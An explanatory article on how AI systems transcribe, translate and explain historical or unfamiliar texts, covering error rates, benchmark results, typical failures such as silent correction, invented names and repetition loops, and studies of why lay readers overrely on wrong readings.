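# How lay users can check AI readings of texts they cannot read themselves

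## What AI reads for people, and what they cannot check

An AI reading is a transcription, translation or plain-language version of a text produced by an artificial intelligence system. Libraries and archives have used software to read printed pages for decades. Since 2023, general-purpose chatbots have also accepted photographs, so anyone with a phone can ask what a page says. Many who ask are lay users, meaning people who cannot read the text's script, language or technical vocabulary. They can tell at once whether the answer makes sense, but they cannot check whether it matches the text.

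A chatbot will give fluent answers to people who struggle with a text for different reasons. A descendant might find a family letter in a cursive that schools stopped teaching generations ago. He would understand it if someone read it aloud, but he cannot make out the handwriting. A collector might buy a single leaf in a script she cannot name, without being sure which way up it goes. A patient might open a specialist's report that is clearly printed in his own language but not understand the vocabulary.

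Some of these users can check more than others. The descendant can question a sentence that no relative would have written, and the patient can compare the numbers and drug names in the plain version with those in the report. The collector has little besides the shapes of the marks to check against.

### From the image to the explanation

A single answer can involve up to four stages. The user supplies an image, software transcribes it, a model translates the transcription, and a model explains the translation. The patient's report needs only the explanation, while the collector's leaf needs all four stages. In a chat window, all the stages may run in one request, and the user may see only the final result.

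Such chains now process whole archives. *Medieval Handwriting Recognition Workflow* describes one from March 2026, in which an AI agent downloaded images of medieval registers from a Spanish archive portal, sent each image to Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for transcription, merged the two outputs and translated entire registers. Nobody had transcribed these documents at scale before, so most pages have no earlier transcription to compare with the new one.

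A transcription error can pass unnoticed into the translation and explanation. A 15th-century pilgrim's account in German contains the line "vnd die insel ist bi ccc mil wit", or roughly "and the island is some 300 miles wide". If the transcription loses one c, the translation gives 200 miles in fluent English, and the explanation might add that medieval travellers often guessed at distances, which would make even an odd figure look reasonable. Translation also hides the visible signs of a garbled transcription, because translation models write smooth sentences from bad input as readily as from good.

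*CHURRO* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI on historical documents, shows an 18th-century Dutch letter that a small model could not transcribe. The model instead wrote text such as "Dit is een brief," which translates correctly as "This is a letter" but gives none of the letter's contents.

Errors can also arise before the software recognizes any letters. It first has to locate the text on the page and determine the order of the columns, and Crosilla, Klic and Colavizza (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition* that mistakes at this stage carry over into recognition. Semnani and colleagues found major reading-order errors in 42% of a sample of 50 pages transcribed by the same small model. The historian Mark Humphries argues in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* (2026) that transcription errors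 compound, and that whatever researchers build on a faulty transcription will fail.

### Two kinds of software

A traditional recogniser is software trained only to turn images of print or handwriting into characters. *Unlocking the Archives* (Humphries, Leddy and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. The software cleans the image by removing specks, straightening the page and converting it to black and white. Then it cuts the text into lines, and often into words and characters. It extracts visual features, such as strokes and edges, from each piece and matches them with patterns from its training. It has little or no model of what the text is likely to be about. When the letters are of an unfamiliar kind, it outputs the most similar shapes from its training. For example, *DictaRashi* (2026) reports that recognisers trained on the ordinary square Hebrew alphabet output the most similar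 square letters when given Rashi script, the typeface of many rabbinic commentaries, and get more than 30% of characters wrong.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and writes text, a word or part of a word at a time. It predicts each piece from the image and from what it has already written. Because developers train VLMs on enormous quantities of text, the prediction also draws on a language prior, an expectation of which words are likely, apart from what the image shows. This prior helps the model read a faded word in the middle of a clear sentence, just as context helps people read old handwriting. But it also leads the model to write a likely word where the marks on the page do not support one.

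One result in *CHURRO* suggests how much these models rely on context. The researchers used a conventional Microsoft system to find the boxes of text on each page, then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro one box at a time instead of the whole page. Gemini's average score on handwriting fell from 63.6 to 40.4 out of 100, below the Microsoft system's own score. Badly drawn boxes may account for some of the drop, but another likely reason is that each box contains too little surrounding text for the model to apply its language prior.

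Traditional recognisers and VLMs have begun to merge. Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026) describes a wave of VLMs tuned for transcription, some of which return the position of every word on the page. Lay users can still spot a traditional recogniser's failures more easily, because it tends to produce visible nonsense when it cannot read a text, while a VLM can produce fluent prose.

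### Counting errors

Researchers measure a transcription against a correct text that an expert has prepared. The character error rate (CER) is

CER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of characters the software substituted, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted, and N the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to whole words.

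If a model reads the pilgrim's line as "und die insel ist bi cc mil wit", it has substituted u for v in the first word and dropped one c from the number, so S = 1, D = 1 and I = 0. The correct text has 32 characters, counting spaces, and 8 words. The CER is 2/32, or 6.25%. The two errors are in different words, so the WER is 2/8, or 25%. The WER is usually higher than the CER because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. Humphries and colleagues put the normal ratio at three or four to one.

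The formula gives both errors the same weight. Writing "und" for "vnd" modernizes the spelling without changing the meaning, whereas the missing c misplaces a coastline by a hundred miles. A reading with a low error rate can therefore still contain a disastrous error, while spelling and punctuation may account for most of a high rate.

Figures from different tests are also hard to compare. Some researchers ignore spaces, which gives the reading above a CER of 8%. Semnani and colleagues instead divide the number of edits by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from one, which gives a similarity score, here 93.75 out of 100. Deciding what the correct text is also takes judgement. El Jamiy, Msalek and colleagues (2026), in *ATHAAR*, cite a comparison in which crowd workers' and archivists' transcriptions of 18th-century Venetian records differed in 10.5% to 13.3% of characters.

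The larger difficulty is that both formulas require the correct text, which lay users don't have. A published error rate measures how a model did on other people's pages, and it predicts how the model will do on a user's own page only to the extent that the pages are alike.

### How accurate the readings are in late 2026

Users can expect AI to read English handwriting from the 18th and 19th centuries very accurately. Humphries measured a character error rate of 1.67% for Gemini 3 Pro, a model that Google has since replaced. Other texts can be far harder to read, even within one language.

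RISE, a research-support group at the University of Basel, maintains a set of tests on historical documents. In its results from early October 2026, the leading models score between 98 and 99 out of 100 on German print in Fraktur, the old Gothic typeface. The best of them reaches 88 on the 15th-century manuscript that contains the pilgrim's line. RISE's *medieval manuscripts* gives error rates for 118 tests as of 20 November 2026. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon share the lowest character error rate, 8.8%, and the median is 29.6%. Marginal notes raise these rates, since models typically misread about 19% of the main text and 37% of the first marginal note.

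The Basel ranking also gives people reason not to trust a model just because it is new. Twenty-nine models tie for first place, including Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, while Gemini 4 Neon, which RISE tested on 19 November 2026, ranks around 115th. The test covers only 12 pages by two scribes. It also gives the worst possible score to an answer in the wrong format, so a low rank doesn't necessarily mean that a model misread the pages.

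*CHURRO* offers the widest comparison across languages. Its test pages predate the mid-20th century, with 30 pages for each language in print or handwriting. The table gives similarity scores for some of the handwritten ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best commercial model at the time, and CHURRO is a small vision-language model that the researchers trained on historical pages.

| Handwritten language | Gemini 2.5 Pro | CHURRO |
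|---|---|---|
| Italian | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Arabic | 87.0 | 77.5 |
| English | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| German | 73.9 | 83.1 |
| Latin | 66.5 | 70.9 |
| Greek | 54.6 | 67.4 |
| Turkish | 45.7 | 69.1 |
| Hebrew | 30.4 | 42.3 |
| Japanese | 18.0 | 59.6 |
| Sanskrit | 15.8 | 21.5 |

Newer models would do better on many of these pages, so the scores are out of date, but the differences between them are more informative. Scores depend on the particular pages as well as the language, which is why English does not come first. Gemini scored 89.7 on printed Sanskrit and 15.8 on handwritten Sanskrit. For Chinese, it scored 74.6 on handwriting and 6.6 on print, since many of the printed pages are newspaper spreads with vertical text and irregularly shaped articles. There is therefore no single answer to how well AI reads Chinese, and a general answer would not help a user much in judging its reading of a particular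 page.

The newest AI models can now read some less common scripts fairly accurately. *DictaRashi* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reads printed Rashi script with a character error rate of 2.90% and a word error rate of 8.46%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 3.85% and 9.48%. Five of the eight commercial models tested still had character error rates between 7.5% and 18.3%. A small recogniser that the researchers trained for the script had the lowest character error rate, at 0.86%.

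Specialised training makes a similar difference elsewhere. Lakota, a Native American language, uses the Latin alphabet with extra marks, so any model will be familiar with most of the letter shapes but not the words. *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026) reports that training models on Lakota reduced the error rate from 32.6% to between 6.2% and 6.7%. *UniLipi* (2026) presents a single recogniser for 13 scripts of historical Indian manuscripts, with a character error rate of 5.1% on Newar and 12.4% on Grantha. These tools help lay users who know which script is on the page and that a tool for it exists, but the collector knows neither.

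The most relevant test for her is *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026). It uses generated images of sentences in 158 scripts and measures how often a model transcribes a sentence with a CER of 5% or less. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did so for 95.3% of sentences in the Latin alphabet and 82.7% in nine other widely used scripts, such as Arabic and Thai. In the remaining 148 scripts, it transcribed only 7.7% that accurately. Those scripts include Ethiopic, Khmer and Sinhala, which tens of millions of people use every day. The images were clean computer type, which is easier to read than a photograph of an old leaf. But the test dates from April 2026 and left out the largest commercial models, and the Rashi results suggest that the best current ones would score higher.

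How the models failed matters more to the collector than how often they failed. Averaged over all scripts and models, only 12.5% of outputs were in the right script. In 68.4% of cases the model wrote in another script, typically a more common related one. Gujarati, for example, came out as Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Only 6% of outputs were blank. When the researchers told one model, GPT-4.1, the language, the script and the exact set of characters in the image, its results did not change for 125 of 149 scripts.

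The people least able to check a reading are also the most likely to receive a wrong one, probably without a warning. Explicit warnings do occur, but they seem to be rare. MF, a Norwegian school of theology, gave one Latin manuscript page to several systems and found that only Claude marked omissions where it had no answer, and it did so only occasionally.

### Finding an error and correcting it

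A check can show that a reading contains an error without showing what the correct reading is. Humphries compares transcriptions from different models on the premise that where two of them give different words, at least one must be wrong. A person then looks at the image and decides what it says. The collector can compare transcriptions as well as any historian, but deciding what the page says usually requires someone who can read it.

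A person who knows no German can still settle some disagreements between models. If one model returns "ccc" and another "cc", they can look at the line and count the letters. Spelling variants are harder to judge. In the expert's transcription of one page, the scribe wrote the pilgrim's word for the Venetians as "venediger" twice and "venedier" once. If the models disagreed over the odd spelling, a user who took "venedier" for a slip and changed it to "venediger" would introduce an error.

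Finding an error is useful even to someone who cannot correct it. The descendant can leave a doubtful name out of the family tree, or pay an expert to read one line instead of four pages, and the patient can ask the specialist about a single sentence. People tend to conclude too much from a check that finds nothing. It rules out only the errors it could reveal, and comparing two models' readings will not reveal a missing c if both models dropped it.

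Correcting a doubtful reading requires information from another source, whether the marks themselves, a competent reader or an independent record. A parish register that gives the letter-writer's name can show that the AI misread the name and supply the correct one, but it cannot correct the rest of the letter.

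## How AI readings go wrong

A vision-language model can misread clear writing. Suppose a pupil writes 37 × 9 = 533. The correct answer is 333, but the first digit after the equals sign is plainly a 5. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, gave models hundreds of false sums like this one, assembled from people's recorded pen strokes, and asked for transcriptions. Sometimes a model wrote the correct answer instead of the one on the page, even though it could read the digit when the researchers asked for that digit alone. A teacher marking from such a transcription would mark the pupil's wrong answer as correct. Four traditional recognisers trained on handwritten mathematics substituted the correct answer only 3 times in 1,600 readings.

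### How a likely reading outweighs the ink

The error comes from how these models produce text. At each step of a transcription, the model computes a probability for every piece of text it could write next, given the image and the text so far, and usually writes the most probable one.

Once the model has written "37 × 9 =", it has two kinds of evidence about the next digit. The shape on the page suggests 5, but the numbers 37 and 9 suggest 3, the first digit of the correct answer, presumably because most of the sums in the training data were correct. If the arithmetic outweighs the shape, the model writes 3, and nothing in the output shows that the evidence conflicted.

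Kawakatsu and Ishiyama measured how strongly a digit's shape and the surrounding arithmetic influenced four models. They put pixel-identical copies of a digit into different sums and compared the model's probability for the written digit with its probability for a rival. In a full transcription, arithmetic that favoured the rival cut the odds on the written digit by a factor of roughly 300 to 40,000, depending on the model. When the researchers asked for the digit alone, the same surroundings cut the odds by a factor of only 2 to 25. The odds strongly favour a clearly written digit to begin with, so it usually remained more probable, but the rival was more probable in 5% to 15% of the images. For one model, blocking access to the numbers before the equals sign reduced that share from 15% to 3.7%, which suggests the arithmetic was largely responsible.

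When the models copied the same false sums from typed text, they changed at most 0.7% of them, so they do not simply correct every false sum they handle. Asked for the digit first and then the whole sum, one model gave the digit as written and then a different one in the sum in up to 13.7% of its replies.

Some of the corrections could be accidents, since a model that misreads digits will occasionally write the right answer by chance. The researchers estimated how often each model's ordinary misreadings would produce a correction. In 900 readings of false sums, GPT-6 Luna corrected 31, against 4 expected by accident, and Claude Opus 5.5 corrected 11, against 1.6. GPT-6.1 Sol corrected 10, against 2.9, which is too few to rule out ordinary misreading. The rates were much higher on photographs of full written solutions containing one wrong number, where ten models that anyone can download wrote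 the correct value instead in 7% to 32% of readings.

AI models can misread words in the same way. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced several words of an ordinary sentence with absurd ones and gave the printed result to DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model built for transcription. The print was clear, but the model read "Squeaker" as "Square" and "rebound" as "rebroadcast".

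In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) looked inside a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, as it read single words whose letters they had scrambled. At one early stage of processing, the model gave the altered word about twice as much attention as the original, so it had not overlooked the scrambling. Whether it restored the original word depended on how much the scrambling had changed the set of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Of the 20 words it restored, 19 were in the quarter for which these numbers had changed least.

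The model wrongly restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, but none with eight or more. It never restored a word whose letters the researchers had replaced at random, because nothing familiar remained. The danger therefore seems greatest where the text differs only slightly from something common, as when an unusual surname is one letter away from a popular one.

### How much models rewrite

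Lee and colleagues also built FaithC4, a set of 1,455 typeset pages in English, Chinese and Korean, to compare how faithfully 15 systems transcribe altered text. They changed about 5% of the characters on each page by scrambling words or by substituting random or similar-looking characters, and kept an unaltered copy for comparison. A faithful transcription of an altered page reproduces the resulting nonsense.

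The alterations raised the word error rates of two traditional recognisers by less than 0.8 percentage points in English. Error rates rose by 0.1 to 3.4 points for vision-language models built for transcription and by up to 6.9 points for general-purpose ones. Gemini-3-Flash was an exception among the general-purpose models, as its rate rose by at most 0.23 points.

The researchers then sorted each system's mistakes on scrambled English words. In 58.63% of its mistakes, olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for transcription, wrote the original, unscrambled word. For Gemini-3-Flash and the two traditional recognisers, the figure was 0%. The systems copied most scrambled words correctly. olmOCR got 4.81% of them wrong, so it unscrambled only about 3 in every 100. InternVL3.5-4B made more mistakes and unscrambled about 5 in every 100.

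Scrambling some words on a page also made Qwen3-VL-4B misread more of the unaltered words. It misread 0.40% of words on clean pages and 2.93% of the unaltered words on pages with scrambled words, about seven times the rate. Gemini-3-Flash's rate hardly changed.

In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in Ancient Greek and Arabic. They shuffled the letters in each sentence while keeping word lengths the same, typeset the result and compared each system's transcription with the shuffled text. The table shows how many percentage points the shuffling added to the median character error rate. Kraken and Tesseract are traditional recognisers, and the other five are vision-language models.

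| System | Ancient Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 2.79 | 2.53 |
| Tesseract | 6.05 | 5.65 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 12.61 | 14.26 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 12.62 | 23.56 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 17.09 | 11.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.85 | 10.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 42.45 | 26.24 |

In both languages, the output of every vision-language model differed more from the altered text than the output of either traditional recogniser. Shuffling whole words made little difference, adding at most 1.65 points. The models therefore seem to depend more on familiar spellings than on familiar word order.

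The test cannot show that the models were restoring real words, because they may just handle strange letter sequences badly. Karamolegkou and colleagues therefore compared the probability of each piece of text with and without the image. Where olmOCR had replaced a Greek word with a different one, the wrong word tended to remain fairly likely without the image, as one would expect of a guess. Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong words tended to become unlikely without the image, so they depended heavily on what was on the page. A fluent wrong word can therefore come from a misread shape as well as from a guess.

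All five models are small by current standards, so the results are better evidence about vision-language models in general than about the best ones available today.

### Corrected spelling and false archaism

In silent correction, an AI replaces what is written with a more usual spelling or word without saying so. Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026), in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, trained a Qwen model on 18th-century English print and found that it changed "Antient history" to "Ancient history" and "imploy their thoughts" to "employ their thoughts". A family historian might not mind, since the meaning survives, but someone using spelling to date a text or identify its author would lose the evidence.

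The corrections are also inconsistent. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 systems on typewritten records from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Qwen 3.6 corrected the typist's "avejas" but left "permamentes", a slip for "permanentes". So a user who finds an odd spelling in the output can't conclude that the model copied everything else faithfully. Another model, Surya, corrected fewer spellings but tended to turn unclear Spanish words into English ones.

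AI models sometimes replace a word with a more common one that has a different meaning. The Qwen model that Vesalainen and colleagues trained read "rigorously enforced" as "merely enforced", which nearly reverses the sense. It also read "Groans of the Britains" as "Gentleman of the Britains".

A prior can also make a text look older than it is. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, tested 12 models on 1,029 pages from Russian books of the later 18th century. Peter the Great had removed several letters of the old Slavonic alphabet from Russian type early in that century. GPT-4o inserted such letters in 59% of the files, for instance writing ѡ and ѧ where the printer had used the ordinary о and я.

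The insertions were systematic, with ѧ typically replacing я in the endings of reflexive verbs, where a medieval scribe might have used it. Levchenko suggests that models associate archaic letters with old text in general because their training data mixes Russian from many centuries without labelling the periods. Claude 3.7 and Qwen2.5 inserted very few of these letters. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of those tested, so 59% may not be the current rate. The error is still a useful warning because people usually expect software to modernize old texts rather than add archaic letters.

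### Changed names and numbers

Context helps a model with common words much more than with names. Only a few kinds of word can follow "the prisoner was taken to the", but almost any surname can follow "Señor". Numbers pose the same problem, since nothing in the pilgrim's sentence makes 300 miles more likely than 200. If the model relies on its prior here, it will tend to produce a common name or number, which may not be the one on the page.

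In the Uruguayan records, Gardella and colleagues found that models replaced people's names with other people's names and one country with another. The typing was clearly legible in most of these cases. The sentences still read naturally because each substitute was the same kind of name as the original.

Such errors barely affect the character error rate. If a model writes "Paraguay" for "Uruguay" on a page of 2,000 characters, the mistake takes three edits to correct and adds 3/2,000, or 0.15%, to the rate. Leaving the accents off 20 Spanish words on the same page would add 1%, although a reader would still understand them all.

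In *Lighthouse*, Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot of the same name for civil rights archives in South Carolina. In a pilot, vision-language models produced fluent and broadly accurate transcriptions of handwritten documents, but were less reliable on the names of people, organizations and places. Partly for this reason, the team rejected these models and instead cleaned up its transcriptions from 2018, which a conventional program had produced. Those were poor, and one reduced a printed page to two words, but the team preferred losing information to adding false information.

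Expectations about language don't help a model read codes and reference numbers. Lee and colleagues asked models to extract ten-character product codes from 150 real documents and scored the results from 0 to 100, penalising both missed and wrong codes. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 35 when it worked directly from the images. When the traditional recogniser docTR transcribed the pages first and a language model then picked out the codes, the score was 96. The task included finding the codes as well as reading them, so misreading may not explain the whole difference. Still, a user who needs an inventory number or a shelf mark has reason to check each character.

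### Invented passages

An unsupported reading is plausible text with no basis in the marks on the page. Damage is a common cause. Some of the Uruguayan pages, which came from microfilm, have areas so degraded that no text can be recovered. The researchers told the models to write "ilegible" for anything unreadable and not to invent missing text, but most of the models they show for one such area produced plausible words. The words differed from model to model, which suggests that they came from the models' priors rather than from faint traces of ink.

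Models can also invent text when a page is clear. Gardella and colleagues found that models added people to lists of names, even where the typing was easy to read. Lists are probably risky because another surname is always a likely continuation of a column of surnames. For a family historian or a human-rights investigator, a list of names may be the most valuable page in the file.

Invented text may also come from elsewhere in the same document. In Lee and colleagues' single-word test, Qwen3-VL-4B sometimes answered with a prominent word from the surrounding page. It read a scrambled "Leonardo" as "innovation" in an article about disruptive innovation, and "health" as "keto" in a listing for an audiobook about the keto diet. These answers fit the page's subject, so a reader has little reason to doubt them.

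AI models can also invent things when they explain a text. The historian Jesús Sanjurjo and his colleagues use AI to read 19th-century registers from the royal prison in Havana. *The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) reports that when they asked models to draft prisoners' biographies, the models kept writing stories of adversity, striving and redemption, whatever the instructions. The registers seldom record redemption, and more often record reoffending, transfers and fever.

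Invented passages seem to be uncommon in some settings. Humphries found none in a test of 10,060 words. But a low rate does not help a user recognize the invented passages that do occur.

### Missing text and loops

Sanjurjo, who has spent most working days for a year with the Havana registers, considers omission the typical error of AI transcription. The model he uses reads the clerks' handwriting quickly and mostly accurately, but it leaves out things such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the short line recording a prisoner's death. Without that line, the entry still looks complete, and the prisoner seems to have survived.

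Sanjurjo argues that omissions are harder to find than inventions because anyone who checks will notice an invented detail. That is true for a historian who can compare the transcription with the page, but a lay user who can't read the page would miss both kinds of error.

Omissions can be much smaller or much larger than a line. The Qwen model tested by Vesalainen and colleagues dropped the emperor's name and the reference from an index entry beginning "Vespasian, i. 6. and succeeded by Julius Frontinus". Some models in the Uruguayan study skipped the beginning, middle or end of a page.

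In a repetition loop, the model stops transcribing and writes the same word, phrase or symbol over and over. Once a phrase has appeared several times, it can become the most likely continuation. Gardella and colleagues often saw loops begin at long rows of dots, such as those on forms. Traditional recognisers rarely have this problem because the length of the line limits the length of their output.

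Loops, in which a model repeats text over and over, are rare but produce many errors. Karamolegkou and colleagues found them in 0.1% to 1.5% of Arabic lines, depending on the model, and in none of the output from Kraken or Tesseract. LightOnOCR-1B looped on 49 lines, with an average character error rate of 6,894%, or about 69 errors for every character in the correct text. The rate can exceed 100% because every inserted character counts as an error.

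A few failures of this size can distort a model's average. In the Uruguayan study, Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had the lowest median character error rate of any system, 1.72%, but its mean was 11.17%. That mean was slightly worse than docTR's 10.23%, although docTR's median was higher, at 5.74%. The median describes the typical page, while the mean also includes the few very bad ones. Nine pages with an error rate of 1.7% and one with a rate of 96% would give almost the same mean as Qwen's. A user with a single page can expect a very good transcription from Qwen, with a small chance of a terrible one.

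### When the prior helps

The same prior also helps the model read text that would otherwise be unreadable. Vesalainen and colleagues compared their Qwen model with TrOCR, a model built only for transcription, on about 10,000 lines of historical English print. Qwen's character error rate was 0.60%, against 1.05% for TrOCR. On harsh black-and-white scans, the rates were 0.77% for Qwen and 1.46% for TrOCR. The researchers conclude that having fewer errors may outweigh the risk of silent changes, even for scholarly editions, if editors know what kinds of change to expect.

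Context can lead models to correct what they read, but it can also help them read accurately. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama cut their sums into single symbols and had the models read each one alone, most of the corrections disappeared, but the share of true sums transcribed exactly also fell by 24 to 85 percentage points. In Levchenko's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 3.36% on whole pages and 9.35% on single lines. Claude 3.7 did better on single lines, so context does not always help.

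People also rely on expectations when they read. *WildHandBench* (2026), a test of handwritten documents, attributes 63% to 79% of models' errors and 49% of human readers' errors to language priors. It counts an error as prior-driven if a language model assigns a higher probability to the wrong text than to the right one. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama point out that this criterion ignores whether the two look alike, so the figures probably include some ordinary misreadings. The difference between models and people is more informative than either figure.

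Some recent models rewrite very little. Gemini-3-Flash did about as well as the traditional recognisers on the altered English pages in FaithC4, and its error rate on the unaltered pages was only 0.34%. So a model can have strong language ability and still transcribe faithfully. But a user cannot identify such a model from its accuracy on normal text. Qwen3.5-4B misread the same share of words as Gemini-3-Flash on clean pages, but five times as many when some of the words were scrambled.

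Telling models to transcribe text exactly, errors included, helps somewhat. When Lee and colleagues gave two models this instruction, it reduced the damage from altered text by roughly 30% to 50% but made the models slightly less accurate on normal pages. With a similar instruction, all ten downloadable models that Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tested corrected fewer sums, but six still did so clearly more often than their ordinary misreadings would explain.

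### Which errors show in the output

Whether a lay user can notice an error depends on what they know. The descendant with the family letter knows the language but can't read the handwriting, while the collector knows neither the language nor the script of her leaf. The table shows what each could notice from a transcription alone.

| Error | Knows the language | Knows neither language nor script |
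|---|---|---|
| Repetition loop | Yes | Yes |
| Stray computer code or letters from another alphabet | Yes | Usually |
| Garbled words | Yes | No |
| Omission | If a sentence breaks off | Rarely |
| Invented passage | If it contradicts something | No |
| Changed name or number | If they already know the right one | No |
| Silent correction | No | No |
| False archaism | If they know the period's spelling | No |

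The two users differ most in their ability to spot garbled words. TrOCR turned the index entry "lords of, see Lords" into "jects of, see hards", which any English speaker would question. Similar nonsense in Greek letters would look like real text to the collector, who can't read Greek. Even a fluent Arabic speaker might miss an error that forms a real word. In the study by Karamolegkou and colleagues, 44.5% of the Arabic words that vision-language models misread came out as other real words, compared with 21.9% for Kraken and 34.3% for Tesseract.

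If the collector sees only an English translation, she may not notice even a loop, because translation tends to smooth over a bad transcription.

Some errors make an AI reading look more trustworthy. The AI may correct a sum that was wrong on the page so that it adds up, tidy the spelling so that the transcription looks careful, or add archaic letters that make it look authentic. Error rates are a poor guide to how misleading an error is. An AI that gets stuck repeating text can have an error rate in the thousands of percent, but anyone can see the problem, while a wrong country name that adds 0.15% to the rate can go unnoticed.

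## Why readers accept wrong readings

A wrong country name in a fluent transcription does harm only if somebody believes it. Researchers who study how people use AI call accepting an incorrect output "overreliance" and rejecting a correct one "underreliance". Most of their experiments involve quizzes, puzzles or everyday judgements rather than old letters, but they still help to explain why people accept readings they cannot judge.

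### How researchers count reliance

Suppose the descendant asks a model to read 100 names in his family's letters, and it gets 90 right. He rejects 11 that look odd, but 9 of those are correct.

| | He accepts the reading | He rejects the reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading is correct** | Appropriate reliance: 81 | Underreliance: 9 |
| **Reading is wrong** | Overreliance: 8 | Appropriate reliance: 2 |

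His overreliance rate is the share of wrong readings that he accepted, 8/10 or 80%. His underreliance rate is the share of correct readings that he rejected, 9/90 or 10%. On the usual definition, he relied appropriately on the AI for 83 names. If he had accepted everything, his overreliance rate would have been 100%, but he would have made the right decision about 90 names. Rejecting some readings is better than accepting them all only if most of the rejected readings are wrong.

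Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object that nobody can apply this definition until the right answer is known. They propose calling reliance appropriate when a person follows the AI in cases where it is likely to do better than they would. If someone is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, following the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

Under this second definition, it would always be appropriate for the collector to accept a model's reading, because she cannot read her leaf at all and even a poor model will probably do better. That is reasonable if she only wants a best guess. But neither definition covers her other options, which are to leave the leaf undescribed or pay a specialist. Her choice should depend on how likely the reading is to be right and how she plans to use it.

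### Mistranslations in a museum

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to the lay user's situation, with 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, they saw a short Spanish message with an English translation, rated the translation, chose which of two pictures showed the place she described, and rated their confidence. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

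The first and last translations were correct and the middle two were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of three kinds of error:

- Garbled English that still pointed to the right picture, such as "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol", where the last word should have been "tree".
- Fluent English with a changed meaning that did not affect the choice of picture.
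- Fluent English with a changed meaning that pointed to the wrong picture. "Había varias pantallas chicas" means that there were several small screens, but "chicas" can also mean girls, and the translation was "There were several girls in glasses." The wrong picture showed an audience watching a girl in glasses on a large screen.

Of the visitors, 36 reported high proficiency in Spanish, 353 reported some and 63 reported none. The highly proficient visitors noticed every kind of error, and misleading translations did not make their choices less accurate. Those with some Spanish noticed the garbled sentences but not the fluent errors. Those with no Spanish did not rate any kind of wrong translation significantly lower than the correct ones, not even the garbled sentences, which people who knew only English had detected in an earlier test of the sentences. But there were only about 21 visitors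 with no Spanish for each kind of error, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

Misleading translations made people with little or no Spanish choose the wrong picture more often. Their odds of choosing correctly fell to about a ninth of what they were with a good translation (a coefficient of −2.18 in the researchers' statistical model). At that rate, someone who chose correctly nine times in ten with a good translation would do so about half the time with a misleading one.

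People who knew less Spanish were less confident in their choices, but the kind of error did not significantly affect confidence. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who do not know the language overrely on translations because they have no strategy for judging them, rather than because they feel sure the translations are right. Visitors who had lost points to misleading translations were more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish, but this did not help those who knew too little Spanish to make the comparison.

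The study's design may have encouraged visitors to follow the translation. Everyone had to choose a picture, and nobody could consult a Spanish speaker. Even visitors who doubted the translation had little else to go on, so following it was sensible. Many lay users have more time and more options than these visitors had.

Some errors made people slightly less willing to use the translator again. On a five-point scale, their willingness averaged 3.00 after harmless fluent errors, 2.90 after misleading ones and 2.81 after garbled ones. The two lower averages differ significantly from 3.00 but not from each other. Harmless garbling put people off about as much as errors that lost them points, so noticing an error may matter more than the harm it does. Museum visitors found out that a translation had misled them because the researchers told them they had chosen the wrong picture, but the collector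 may never be told that the reading of her leaf is wrong.

She would probably do worse than these visitors for other reasons too. People who volunteer for a language experiment may read more carefully than most, and Spanish shares an alphabet and many recognizable words with English.

### Explanations that a person can check

Someone with no strategy for judging an answer might ask the AI to explain it. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose a model's answer is that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the model also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding the path. This check may only be able to confirm the answer, since a path that crosses a wall does not prove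 that the maze has no way through.

Most explanations do not let readers check whether an AI's reading is correct. A model that wrongly classifies a hostile film review as positive might highlight the phrases that influenced it, such as praise for the special effects. The reader can agree that those phrases are positive and still be misled about the review as a whole.

Fok and Weld collected 29 results from published experiments, looking for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer. The pair did no better than its stronger member in 21 of those, and in the other three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five cases where the explanation did allow verification, the pair beat both the person and the AI. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations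 allowed verification, and the results were already public when they did so.

Checking also takes knowledge. Fok and Weld borrow four conditions from psychologists who studied when a group will adopt a correct answer that one member has found:

- The members share a verbal or mathematical system in which to state the answer.
- They have enough information to reach it.
- Those who could not solve the problem know enough to recognize the solution.
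- The member who solved it has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

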